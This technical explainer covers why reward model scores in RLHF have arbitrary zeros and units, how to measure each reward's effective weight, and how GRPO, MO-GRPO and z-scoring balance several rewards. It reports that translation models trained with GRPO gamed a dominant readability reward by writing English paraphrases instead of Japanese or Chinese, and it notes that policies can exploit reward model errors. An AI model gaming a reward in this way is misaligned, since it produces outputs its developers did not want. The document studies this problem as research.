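# Normalizing reward model scores before combining them in RLHF

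## Why the scores of two reward models cannot simply be added

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone or usefulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its raw score, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer.

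Developers usually want several things from a language model at once. They may have one reward model for helpfulness, which learned from annotators' choices of the more helpful response, and another for harmlessness. Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so the developer multiplies each score by a chosen weight and adds the results:

$$R(x,y) = w_1\, r_1(x,y) + w_2\, r_2(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two raw scores, and $R$ is their sum weighted by the nominal weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Nominal weights of 0.5 and 0.5 treat helpfulness and harmlessness equally only if one point of helpfulness is worth the same as one point of harmlessness, and the usual way of training reward models gives no reason to expect that.

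### What a reward model learns from

Annotators seldom grade responses directly, because two people, or one person in two moods, may grade the same response differently. An annotator instead sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking from paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

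$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A score gap of 0 means that annotators are equally likely to pick either response. A gap of 1 means that they pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, a gap of 2.2 means 90%, and a gap of 4.6 means 99%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that they pick the higher-scoring response, and its unit is the logit.

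Training fits the scores to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Lambert explains that the most common reward model design is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the network's final internal state into one number. The loss on a pair of responses is 0.69 when their scores are equal, about 0.11 when the chosen response scores 2.2 higher, and 2.3 when it scores 2.2 lower.

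### How the scores steer training

The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi$, should earn high scores without drifting far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. They also restate a known result, that the objective has an exact solution:

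$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels $Z(x)$, so the odds between the two responses equal the starting odds times $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between their scores. At $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by about 55. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$. For a weighted sum of two rewards, the gap is $w_1 \Delta r_1 + w_2 \Delta r_2$, so each reward's effect on the policy depends on its nominal weight times the size of its gaps.

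There are too many possible responses to enumerate, so training samples some, scores them and adjusts the policy. Each sampled response receives an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training makes the response more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative). According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the simplest method of this kind can use its samples for only one update, and one large update based on a noisy estimate can destroy the model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how much any update can gain by changing a response's probability, which makes it safe to reuse samples for several small steps. It commonly computes advantages using a value network, which learns to predict the expected reward, so that a response counts as good when its reward exceeds the prediction. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) calls PPO the most widely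 used method in RLHF.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not use a value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 become advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. If a developer gives GRPO a weighted sum of two rewards, it normalizes only the total. Doubling both rewards then leaves the advantages unchanged, but doubling only the helpfulness reward changes them, so GRPO's normalization does not correct a mismatch of scale between the two rewards.

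### An arbitrary zero for every prompt

Suppose someone adds 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracts 40 from every score for another. The Bradley-Terry loss does not move. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so any function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone drops out of the difference:

$$\big(r(x,y_c) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_r) + f(x)\big) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such an $f(x)$. They prove that equivalent functions imply the same preferences between responses and lead to the same optimal policy. The optimal policy is the same because, in the exact solution above, the factor $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ multiplies both the numerator for every response to the prompt and $Z(x)$, so it cancels.

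The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, which makes scores less comparable than if the whole model had one unknown constant. A score of 3 on a tax question and −1 on a request for a poem is no evidence that the tax answer was better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The offset $f(x)$ that a trained network gives each prompt is a by-product of its architecture, initialization and generalization from other prompts, and labels that compare responses to the same prompt don't correct it. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would, because $f(x)$ would no longer cancel. Keeping comparisons within one prompt is still common practice, although Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, found no inherent advantage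 in it.

The arbitrary zeros of the two scores do not affect the optimal policy or GRPO's advantages. The offsets combine into $w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x)$, which depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels out of both. The offsets do matter when a procedure compares raw scores across prompts. A rule such as "treat any harmlessness score above 0 as safe" depends on them, and a standard deviation over a whole dataset mixes them with real differences between responses. PPO's value network also has to learn the offsets before PPO's advantages become informative. Some developers remove the offsets beforehand by centring the scores.

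### What fixes the unit

Rescaling Bradley-Terry scores changes the preference probabilities they predict, so the common description of them as defined only "up to shift and scale" is loose. If a pair of responses has a score gap of 2.2 and annotators agree on the better one 90% of the time, doubling all the scores raises the predicted agreement to 98.8% and worsens the loss on those labels. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the exact result for a set of responses linked by comparisons. If some set of scores reproduces the log-odds of the choices, those scores are unique up to an additive constant.

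The unit comes from an assumption about noise. In the derivation that Sun and colleagues set out, each response has a true value, each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and the annotator picks whichever response then looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows the standard logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula results. That distribution has a fixed spread, a standard deviation of about 1.8, and the spread serves as the measuring rod for the scores. Now let the noise be $\tau$ times as large:

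$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the true value and $\tau$ is the choice temperature. The labels depend only on the ratio $u/\tau$. Reward-model training leaves $\tau$ out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1, so the learned score estimates $u/\tau$.

If the true values of two responses differ by 2.2, annotators with a temperature of 1 prefer the better response 90% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the argument of the logistic function falls to 1.1, and they prefer it 75% of the time. A reward model fitted to the first set of labels learns a gap of 2.2, while one fitted to the noisier labels learns a gap of 1.1. The responses and their true values are the same, but the second gap is half as large because the annotators were less consistent. One unit of a reward model's score is therefore one logit of annotator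 consistency, provided that annotators choose with logistic noise.

A person's choices alone don't determine value and temperature separately, so separating them takes a convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers how much a person cares about each of several rewards from that person's choices between outputs. Multiplying all the inferred weights and the temperature by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the paper requires the weights to sum to one. Another rule would have predicted the choices equally well but produced different numbers.

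Temperatures can differ a lot between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars lay closer to a target angle. The experimenter had set the angles, so the true gap was known. The slope linking the gap to the log-odds of a correct choice ran from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive. Without bias toward either side, a gap of one unit yields 61% correct choices from the least sensitive participant and 94% from the most sensitive. Judging bars is very different from judging chatbot answers, so the factor of six may not carry over, but the experiment shows how much consistency can vary between people judging the same thing.

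Labelers' consistency also varies with the kind of judgement. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two responses are close in value from those that are hard because a large difference takes effort to see. In both cases the labels split close to 50–50, so the Bradley-Terry fit assigns a small score gap. A harmlessness dataset full of subtle dangers could therefore yield a reward model with a narrow spread of scores even where the responses differ greatly in how harmful they are.

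The assumption that preferences come from a single score plus logistic noise is only an approximation. In 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, Xing found more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) than chance would produce, enough to reject every possible assignment of single scores at the 1% level. But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, so the approximation is good for this kind of data.

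### Consistency is a poor stand-in for importance

Even with a perfect Bradley-Terry fit, adding scores would be a problem because the gap between two scores does not show how much an improvement matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare removing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Annotators would favour the improved response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the model assigns the two improvements the same gap. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm using only better-or-worse choices can always find the language model its developer would most prefer, because such choices do not reveal how to trade a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

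Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay for the improvement. Five annotators gave such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. On held-out pairs, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of that margin may come from a difference in units, since a score proportional to the amounts but on another scale would still have squared error. The argument from the spelling error does not depend on this experiment, and it is stronger for a weighted sum, which adds logits of agreement about helpfulness to logits of agreement about harm. Neither set of labels determines how much helpfulness should offset a given amount of harm.

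### When the labels no longer fix the unit

Noise in the labels sets the scale of the scores. If annotators always agree about a pair, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite gap is best. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first option with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. The thousand comparisons produce a sensible gap. The single comparison sends the fitted gap to plus infinity if the first option wins, which has probability 0.73, and to minus infinity if the third wins, which has probability 0.27.

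Preference datasets for language models are much closer to the single comparison. As Sun and colleagues point out, each response typically appears in one pair, so there is no observed frequency of agreement for the gap to match. A neural network keeps its gaps finite partly because it cannot set each one independently, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit how large the gaps become. This limit is missing where similar pairs all have the same label, as they might for blatantly harmful responses. In the fully noiseless case, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyses alongside the noisy one, comparisons give only the order of the responses, so the data do not determine the unit.

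The scale of the scores depends on the training procedure. For a pair with score gap $\Delta$, the loss has a gradient of magnitude $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$ that widens the gap. This magnitude is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.1 at 2.2 and 0.01 at 4.6. It never reaches zero, so longer training on consistently labelled data increases the scale of the scores. Regularization reduces it. Weight decay, for instance, shrinks the parameters of the final linear layer, and halving those parameters halves every score gap without changing any ranking. Accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, depends only on the rankings, so it does not reflect the change in scale.

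Lambert notes that developers mostly train reward models for a single pass over the data because further passes tend to overfit. The spread of the scores can depend a good deal on when training stops. If all pairs had the same score gap, a loss of 0.3 would correspond to a gap of 1.05 and a loss of 0.2 to a gap of 1.51, which is 44% larger.

### Ten reward models, one dataset

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, measured how much scores can differ when the objective, data and training settings are the same. They started from Gemma-2B-it, a small open language model from Google, and about 50,000 preference pairs. They trained one reward model until its loss reached 0.3, added nine more linear output layers beside the original, froze the rest of the network and trained the ten output layers. They then used all ten to score the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench,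 a public test set for reward models.

The variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in each part of the test set. The standard deviation was therefore roughly 1.7 to 3.7 points, on a scale where one point is the difference between 50% and 73% agreement. Arbitrary offsets between the models could account for some of this variation. Banerjee and Gopalan therefore subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score, which cancels any offset. These gaps also varied across the ten models, so the models differed by more than constant offsets.

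The ten models shared a frozen network, and one output layer had already gone through the first stage of training, so they were not fully independent. Independent training would probably have spread the scores further. The published variances also do not separate differences of scale from disagreements about which response is better. Still, if ten output layers on one network produce score gaps of different sizes, a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model with different annotators, guidelines and perhaps stopping points are even less likely to produce matching ones.

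### What happens in the sum

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put responses in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward picks out the same best response. That is correct for one reward model choosing among candidates. It fails for a sum, where stretching one model's scores can reverse the combined order without altering that model's own ranking of anything. Take two responses to one prompt and nominal weights of 0.5 each, with the helpfulness score first and the harmlessness score second:

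- Response A: 0.5 × 6.0 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 2.75
- Response B: 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25

Training favours A because the helpfulness model prefers A by 4, while the harmlessness model prefers B by only 1. B would win only if harmlessness had a nominal weight above 0.8. If every helpfulness score is divided by 8, as noisier annotators or heavier regularization might in effect have done, the totals become 0.125 for A and 0.375 for B. Training now favours B, although both models still rank the responses as before. A reward's effective weight, meaning its actual influence on training, depends on its spread and its correlation with the other rewards over many responses, so it can't be established from one pair.

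## Measuring how much each reward really counts

A training run usually logs every reward for every sampled response, which is enough to compute effective weights. Several methods exist, and they can give very different numbers for the same run. The problem is older than RLHF. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) credits the idea of an effective weight to Stanley and Wang, who wrote about composite test scores around 1970. It also examines six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and finds that a variable's nominal weight hardly ever matched its measured importance.

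### Four measures on one example

Suppose that, among responses to the same prompt, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 4 and harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 1. Both rewards have a nominal weight of 0.5, and $S$ is their weighted sum.

The quickest measure is the nominal weight times the standard deviation, $w_k \sigma_k$. It is 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, so a typical difference in helpfulness changes the sum four times as much as a typical difference in harmlessness. Nominal weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness would make the two products equal. This measure is good enough for a first check of scale, but it leaves out correlation between the rewards.

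The variance share includes it. It is the definition that Paruolo and colleagues attribute to Stanley and Wang:

$$s_k = \frac{w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

The shares sum to one because the terms $w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,S)$ add up to the variance of $S$. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that this identity holds exactly in every finite group, so shares computed from logs also sum to exactly one. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, the variance of $S$ is 0.25 × 16 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.25. Helpfulness contributes 4 of that, or 94%, and harmlessness contributes 0.25, or 6%. This ratio of 16 to 1 is the square of the 4 to 1 ratio from the first measure, so a reported effective weight means little without the name of the measure used.

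Now let the correlation be −0.5, as it might be if the more helpful answers tend to be the riskier ones. The covariance between the two scores is −2, and the variance of $S$ falls to 3.25. Helpfulness now has a share of 108% and harmlessness a share of −8%. A negative share means that responses with a high combined reward tend to have low harmlessness scores. The formula for the optimal policy shows what this does to training. Differentiating the expected reward under that policy gives, for a single prompt,

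$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_k] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(r_k, S)$$

At a very large $\beta$, the optimal policy is the starting model. As $\beta$ decreases, expected helpfulness initially rises by 7 points per unit of $1/\beta$, while expected harmlessness initially falls by 0.5 points per unit, even though its nominal weight is positive. In this example, the share of harmlessness is negative when the correlation is below −0.25, which is minus the ratio of harmlessness's $w_k\sigma_k$ to helpfulness's.

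Paruolo and colleagues object that a quantity that can be negative is not a portion of the variance. More generally, Carlson (2014) shows in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* that a component's own contribution to the variance of a composite is unambiguous only if the components are uncorrelated. Otherwise, some of the variance comes from the covariance between pairs of rewards, and the formula above splits each pair's part equally.

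A third measure is the correlation between a reward and the advantage. Within one group, GRPO's advantage is the sum $S$ shifted and rescaled, so correlating a reward with either gives the same number. In the example, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.97 in both cases, while harmlessness goes from 0.24 to −0.28. Unlike the variance share, this measure also works for quantities that are not in the sum. Response length, for example, may have a variance share of zero, but if the helpfulness model favours long answers, length correlates with the advantage and training will probably lengthen the answers. The correlation is better for predicting what is likely to rise or fall, and the variance share is better for identifying which term of the formula supplies the training signal.

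The last measure is the exchange rate. As Paruolo and colleagues explain, the ratio $w_1/w_2$ is the number of points of the second reward that offset the loss of one point of the first. This measure does not account for spread or correlation.

| Measure | Helpfulness, uncorrelated | Harmlessness, uncorrelated | Helpfulness, correlation −0.5 | Harmlessness, correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
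| Nominal weight × standard deviation | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Variance share | 94% | 6% | 108% | −8% |
| Correlation with the advantage | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.97 | −0.28 |
| Points that offset one point of the other reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exchange rate is the right measure when the points mean something outside the reward model, such as dollars or the number of software tests a program passes. A developer who has decided what a dollar of one thing is worth in terms of another has no reason to change the weights because one reward varies more. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that correlation doesn't call for a correction in that case either. The points of a Bradley-Terry reward model, however, are units of annotator consistency, so there is no particular reason to consider a one-to-one exchange rate fair. Equalizing the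 standard deviations still sets an exchange rate. If the resulting weights are 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, it takes four points of helpfulness to offset one point of harmlessness, and that ratio depends only on the spread of the sampled responses.

### Spread between prompts and spread within them

The standard deviations in the example came from responses to one prompt. Developers more often take them over a whole dataset, where the variance has two parts:

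$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}$$

The variance of a reward model's scores is the sum of the variance of the prompts' mean scores and the average variance among responses to the same prompt. Training can only move probability between responses to the same prompt, so a high mean score for a prompt provides no useful signal. A per-prompt baseline, such as the group mean in GRPO, subtracts each prompt's mean and so removes the variance between prompt means. Without a baseline, a high prompt mean pushes up the probability of every response sampled for that prompt. These pushes cancel on average because the probabilities must sum to one, but in a finite sample they add noise to the update.

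A harmlessness model may give low scores to nearly every answer to a dangerous request and high scores to nearly every answer about cooking. Suppose its scores have a variance of 15 between prompts and 1 within them, while a helpfulness model's scores have a variance of 16, all within prompts. Both have a standard deviation of 4 over the dataset, so equal weights look balanced. But GRPO subtracts each group's mean, which removes the variance between prompts and leaves standard deviations of 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, helpfulness then accounts for 94% of the combined reward's variance and harmlessness for 6%.

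The between-prompt part is large in real reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured it for six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a public set of responses with human ratings. It made up 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores, but almost none of the variance in the human helpfulness ratings on the same prompts. If two uncorrelated rewards had the same standard deviation over the dataset but between-prompt shares of 34% and 64%, equal nominal weights would give them about 65% and 35% of the combined variance, respectively, after subtracting the prompt means.

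Arbitrary offsets don't explain all of the variation in scores between prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, scores still clustered by the original prompt, so the models were partly responding to features shared by responses to the same prompt. Some of the variation also reflects real differences in response quality. On the older HelpSteer set, differences between prompts made up 26% of the variance in human ratings, and subtracting estimated prompt means made all six models worse at picking the best 30% of responses from the whole dataset. This matters for filtering data, but in training, a per-prompt baseline removes differences between prompts whether or not they are real.

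Correlations mislead in the same way. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a language model as a judge of answers to 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the highest-scored of four answers achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Two rewards could likewise correlate positively over a dataset, because both score answers to easy prompts highly, yet correlate negatively within every prompt.

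Only differences from the group mean affect training, so the standard deviations and covariances should be computed after subtracting that mean from each reward separately. The responses should come from the current policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) shows that a reward model can separate one language model's likely responses well and another's hardly at all. Effective weights therefore change as the policy changes, and a measurement on the starting model can go out of date. The paper also proves that low within-prompt reward variance slows training however accurately the reward model ranks responses. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial average within-prompt variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this lower bound ten times larger.

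How to average over groups depends on the algorithm. Suppose $S$ has a variance of 100 in one group, all from helpfulness, and 1 in another, all from harmlessness. Pooling the deviations gives harmlessness a share of 1%. But GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so the advantages have the same variance in both groups. Averaging the two groups' shares gives harmlessness 50%, which describes the training signal better. For an algorithm that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the pooled share is the right one.

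### What GRPO does to a reward with a narrow spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out the correlation measure for GRPO. Let $R_i$ be a reward already multiplied by its nominal weight, $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the sum. With a very large group, the correlation with the advantage $A$ is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}, \qquad X_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)$$

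The numerator is the covariance of $R_i$ with the sum, which equals the variance of $R_i$ plus its covariances with the other rewards. In a finite group, the same formula holds with the group's variances and covariances. Ichihara and colleagues describe the result as the ratio of the reward's standard deviation to that of the sum, $\sigma_i/\sigma$, but this is true only when $X_i$ is zero, as it is for uncorrelated rewards. In the example with a correlation of −0.5, the ratio for harmlessness is +0.28 but the actual correlation is −0.28, so a developer who relied on the ratio would get the direction wrong.

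Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding, and the correlation becomes

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A^{\mathrm{MO}}) = \frac{1 + Z_i}{\sqrt{K + Y}}$$

where $K$ is the number of rewards, $Z_i$ is the sum of reward $i$'s correlations with the others, and $Y$ is the sum of all the $Z_i$. The standard deviations have dropped out, so rescaling a reward no longer changes its influence. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of exactly $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.58 for three.

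Two rewards have equal influence even when they are correlated, because $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the same number. If helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.5 with each other, each would have a correlation of 0.5 with the advantage. Three or more rewards can have unequal influence. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who rates staff by adding standardized scores for publications, teaching and administration. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the formula gives 0.48 for publications and 0.81 for each of the other two.

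### A bandit with three levels of noise

Ichihara and colleagues first tested the method on a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly picks one of 50 options, called arms, and receives three rewards. Each arm has a fixed value drawn from a standard normal distribution. The first reward is that value plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The second is the value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, minus a tenth of the first reward. The third is the value plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy sampled eight arms at each of 5,000 steps, and the experiment used five random seeds.

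MO-GRPO found a better policy sooner than GRPO. GRPO improved the second and third rewards slowly or not at all. So did Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

All three rewards favour the same arms on average, so the test is about noise. For a policy that picks arms at random, the set-up implies variance shares of roughly 103%, −6% and 3%. A negative share would normally indicate conflict, but here it comes from noise that the choice of arm cannot affect, and a better arm raises the second reward too. The third reward depends almost entirely on the arm, but the noise in the first reward hides it in GRPO's sum. A trained reward model, by contrast, gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors are part of the score and the policy can learn to exploit them.

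A score's spread can reflect both information and error, so test theorists compute a separate effective weight for each. *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) gives the example of an exam with 100 multiple-choice questions worth 60% of the points and four free-response questions worth the rest. The multiple-choice part contributes 58% of the variance in the underlying ability that the exam measures but only 32% of the error variance. RLHF logs don't separate information from error, so a reward's large variance share may mean that it is informative or that its errors vary from response to response.

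### Readable Japanese without the Japanese

The translation experiments used two rewards that can conflict. BLEURT, a learned metric, scores a translation's accuracy, and jReadability scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. Ichihara and colleagues trained three language models of about 3 billion parameters to translate from English, using the plain sum of the two rewards. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, then compared the trained models' translations with those of the original models.

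| Model | Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
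| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. The Llama model even stopped writing in Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology has changed people's lives, it wrote a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

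The rewards' standard deviations fit this outcome. In Llama's translations of the test set, jReadability's standard deviation was 2.4 to 3.4 times BLEURT's, depending on the type of text. If the rewards were uncorrelated, jReadability's variance share would be 85% to 92%. These figures pool different prompts, so they are only a rough guide to the within-prompt values. But jReadability also had the consistently larger standard deviation in Sarashina's training logs.

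The same thing happened in translation into Chinese, which used a different readability score. The original Llama model failed to produce Chinese 14.7% of the time. That rate was 68.7% after GRPO, 70.7% after Dr. GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for output in the wrong language. The failure rate fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, with similar win rates of 71.5% and 74.0%. So the collapse required both a dominant reward and a loophole in that reward, and the penalty removed most of the difference between the two methods.

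Another comparison suggests that correcting the scale mattered more than how it was corrected. When Ichihara and colleagues normalized both rewards with a fixed mean and standard deviation from older translation data, the policy did not sacrifice accuracy for readability either, though MO-GRPO did slightly better. The problem also did not appear with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where plain GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left accuracy at 0.68. The study had no human evaluation, so the evidence for better translations comes from automatic judges.

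Giving rewards equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged. In an instruction-following test, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a reward for staying near a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the untrained model's scores. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result when two objectives conflict and both matter. A developer who cared more about answer quality than length would disagree and would need unequal weights, which the study did not test.

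Rewards with equal influence on the advantage may still improve at different rates. *GDPO* (2026) reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often optimizes mainly for that objective, whatever the assigned weights. Variance shares and correlations describe each reward's influence in the current samples, but not how easily the policy can find higher-scoring responses. A formatting rule and a correctness reward could start with equal variance shares, and the model might still learn the format long before its answers became more accurate.

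## Giving each reward model a common zero and unit

The usual remedy for mismatched scores is to convert each one to a z-score, using a mean and a standard deviation from a reference set of responses:

$$z_k(x,y) = \frac{r_k(x,y) - m_k}{s_k}$$

Here $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $k$-th reward model's raw scores over the reference set. For every reward model, a z-score of 1 means one standard deviation above that model's reference mean. Lambert calls this whitening, as much RLHF code does, and reserves "normalization" for mapping scores into the range from 0 to 1.

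Normalizing reward scores in RLHF goes back at least to 2019, when it was applied to a single reward model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during some runs as new labels came in. Each retraining began from a new random output layer, which could have changed the scale abruptly, so they gave every version a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's responses. For a 2020 paper on summarization, OpenAI only shifted the scores, without rescaling them, so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0, according to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces that work. More recent projects use z-scores to balance several rewards. For example, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*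 (2026) z-scores three rewards over each batch so that none dominates because of its scale.

### Which responses set the scale

The developer first picks prompts, which should have the same mix as in training. Suppose harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 3 among responses to a risky prompt and 0.3 among responses to any other prompt. If a tenth of the training prompts are risky, the standard deviation pooled over all training prompts is about 1. A developer who used only risky prompts would get 3, and dividing by it would unintentionally cut the weight of harmlessness to a third.

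The starting model's own responses are the natural choice for scoring, because training begins from them. Ziegler and colleagues used them, and *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes versions of PPO that estimate both statistics from the training prompts and the starting model, then hold them constant. Responses from a preference dataset already exist, but they often come from many different models, so their scores may spread more widely than one model's. With human-written references, zero means the average score of those references, but their spread is largely unrelated to the responses that training will compare.

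Every reward model needs its own normalization statistics, even if it shares its data and settings with another. *The N+ Implementation Details* trained reward models of three sizes on the same summarization data, with four random seeds for each size. At 2.8 billion parameters, the models' mean scores averaged 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds. The spread of scores varied less, averaging 1.36 with a standard deviation of 0.21.

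To compute $s_k$ for an algorithm with a per-prompt baseline, the developer should first sample several responses per prompt and subtract each prompt's mean, as when measuring effective weights. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale, yet a perfectly accurate one with low within-prompt variance still produced a worse policy than less accurate models did.

A few thousand responses are enough for a precise estimate. For roughly normal scores, the relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 1% for 5,000 independent responses and 9% for 64.

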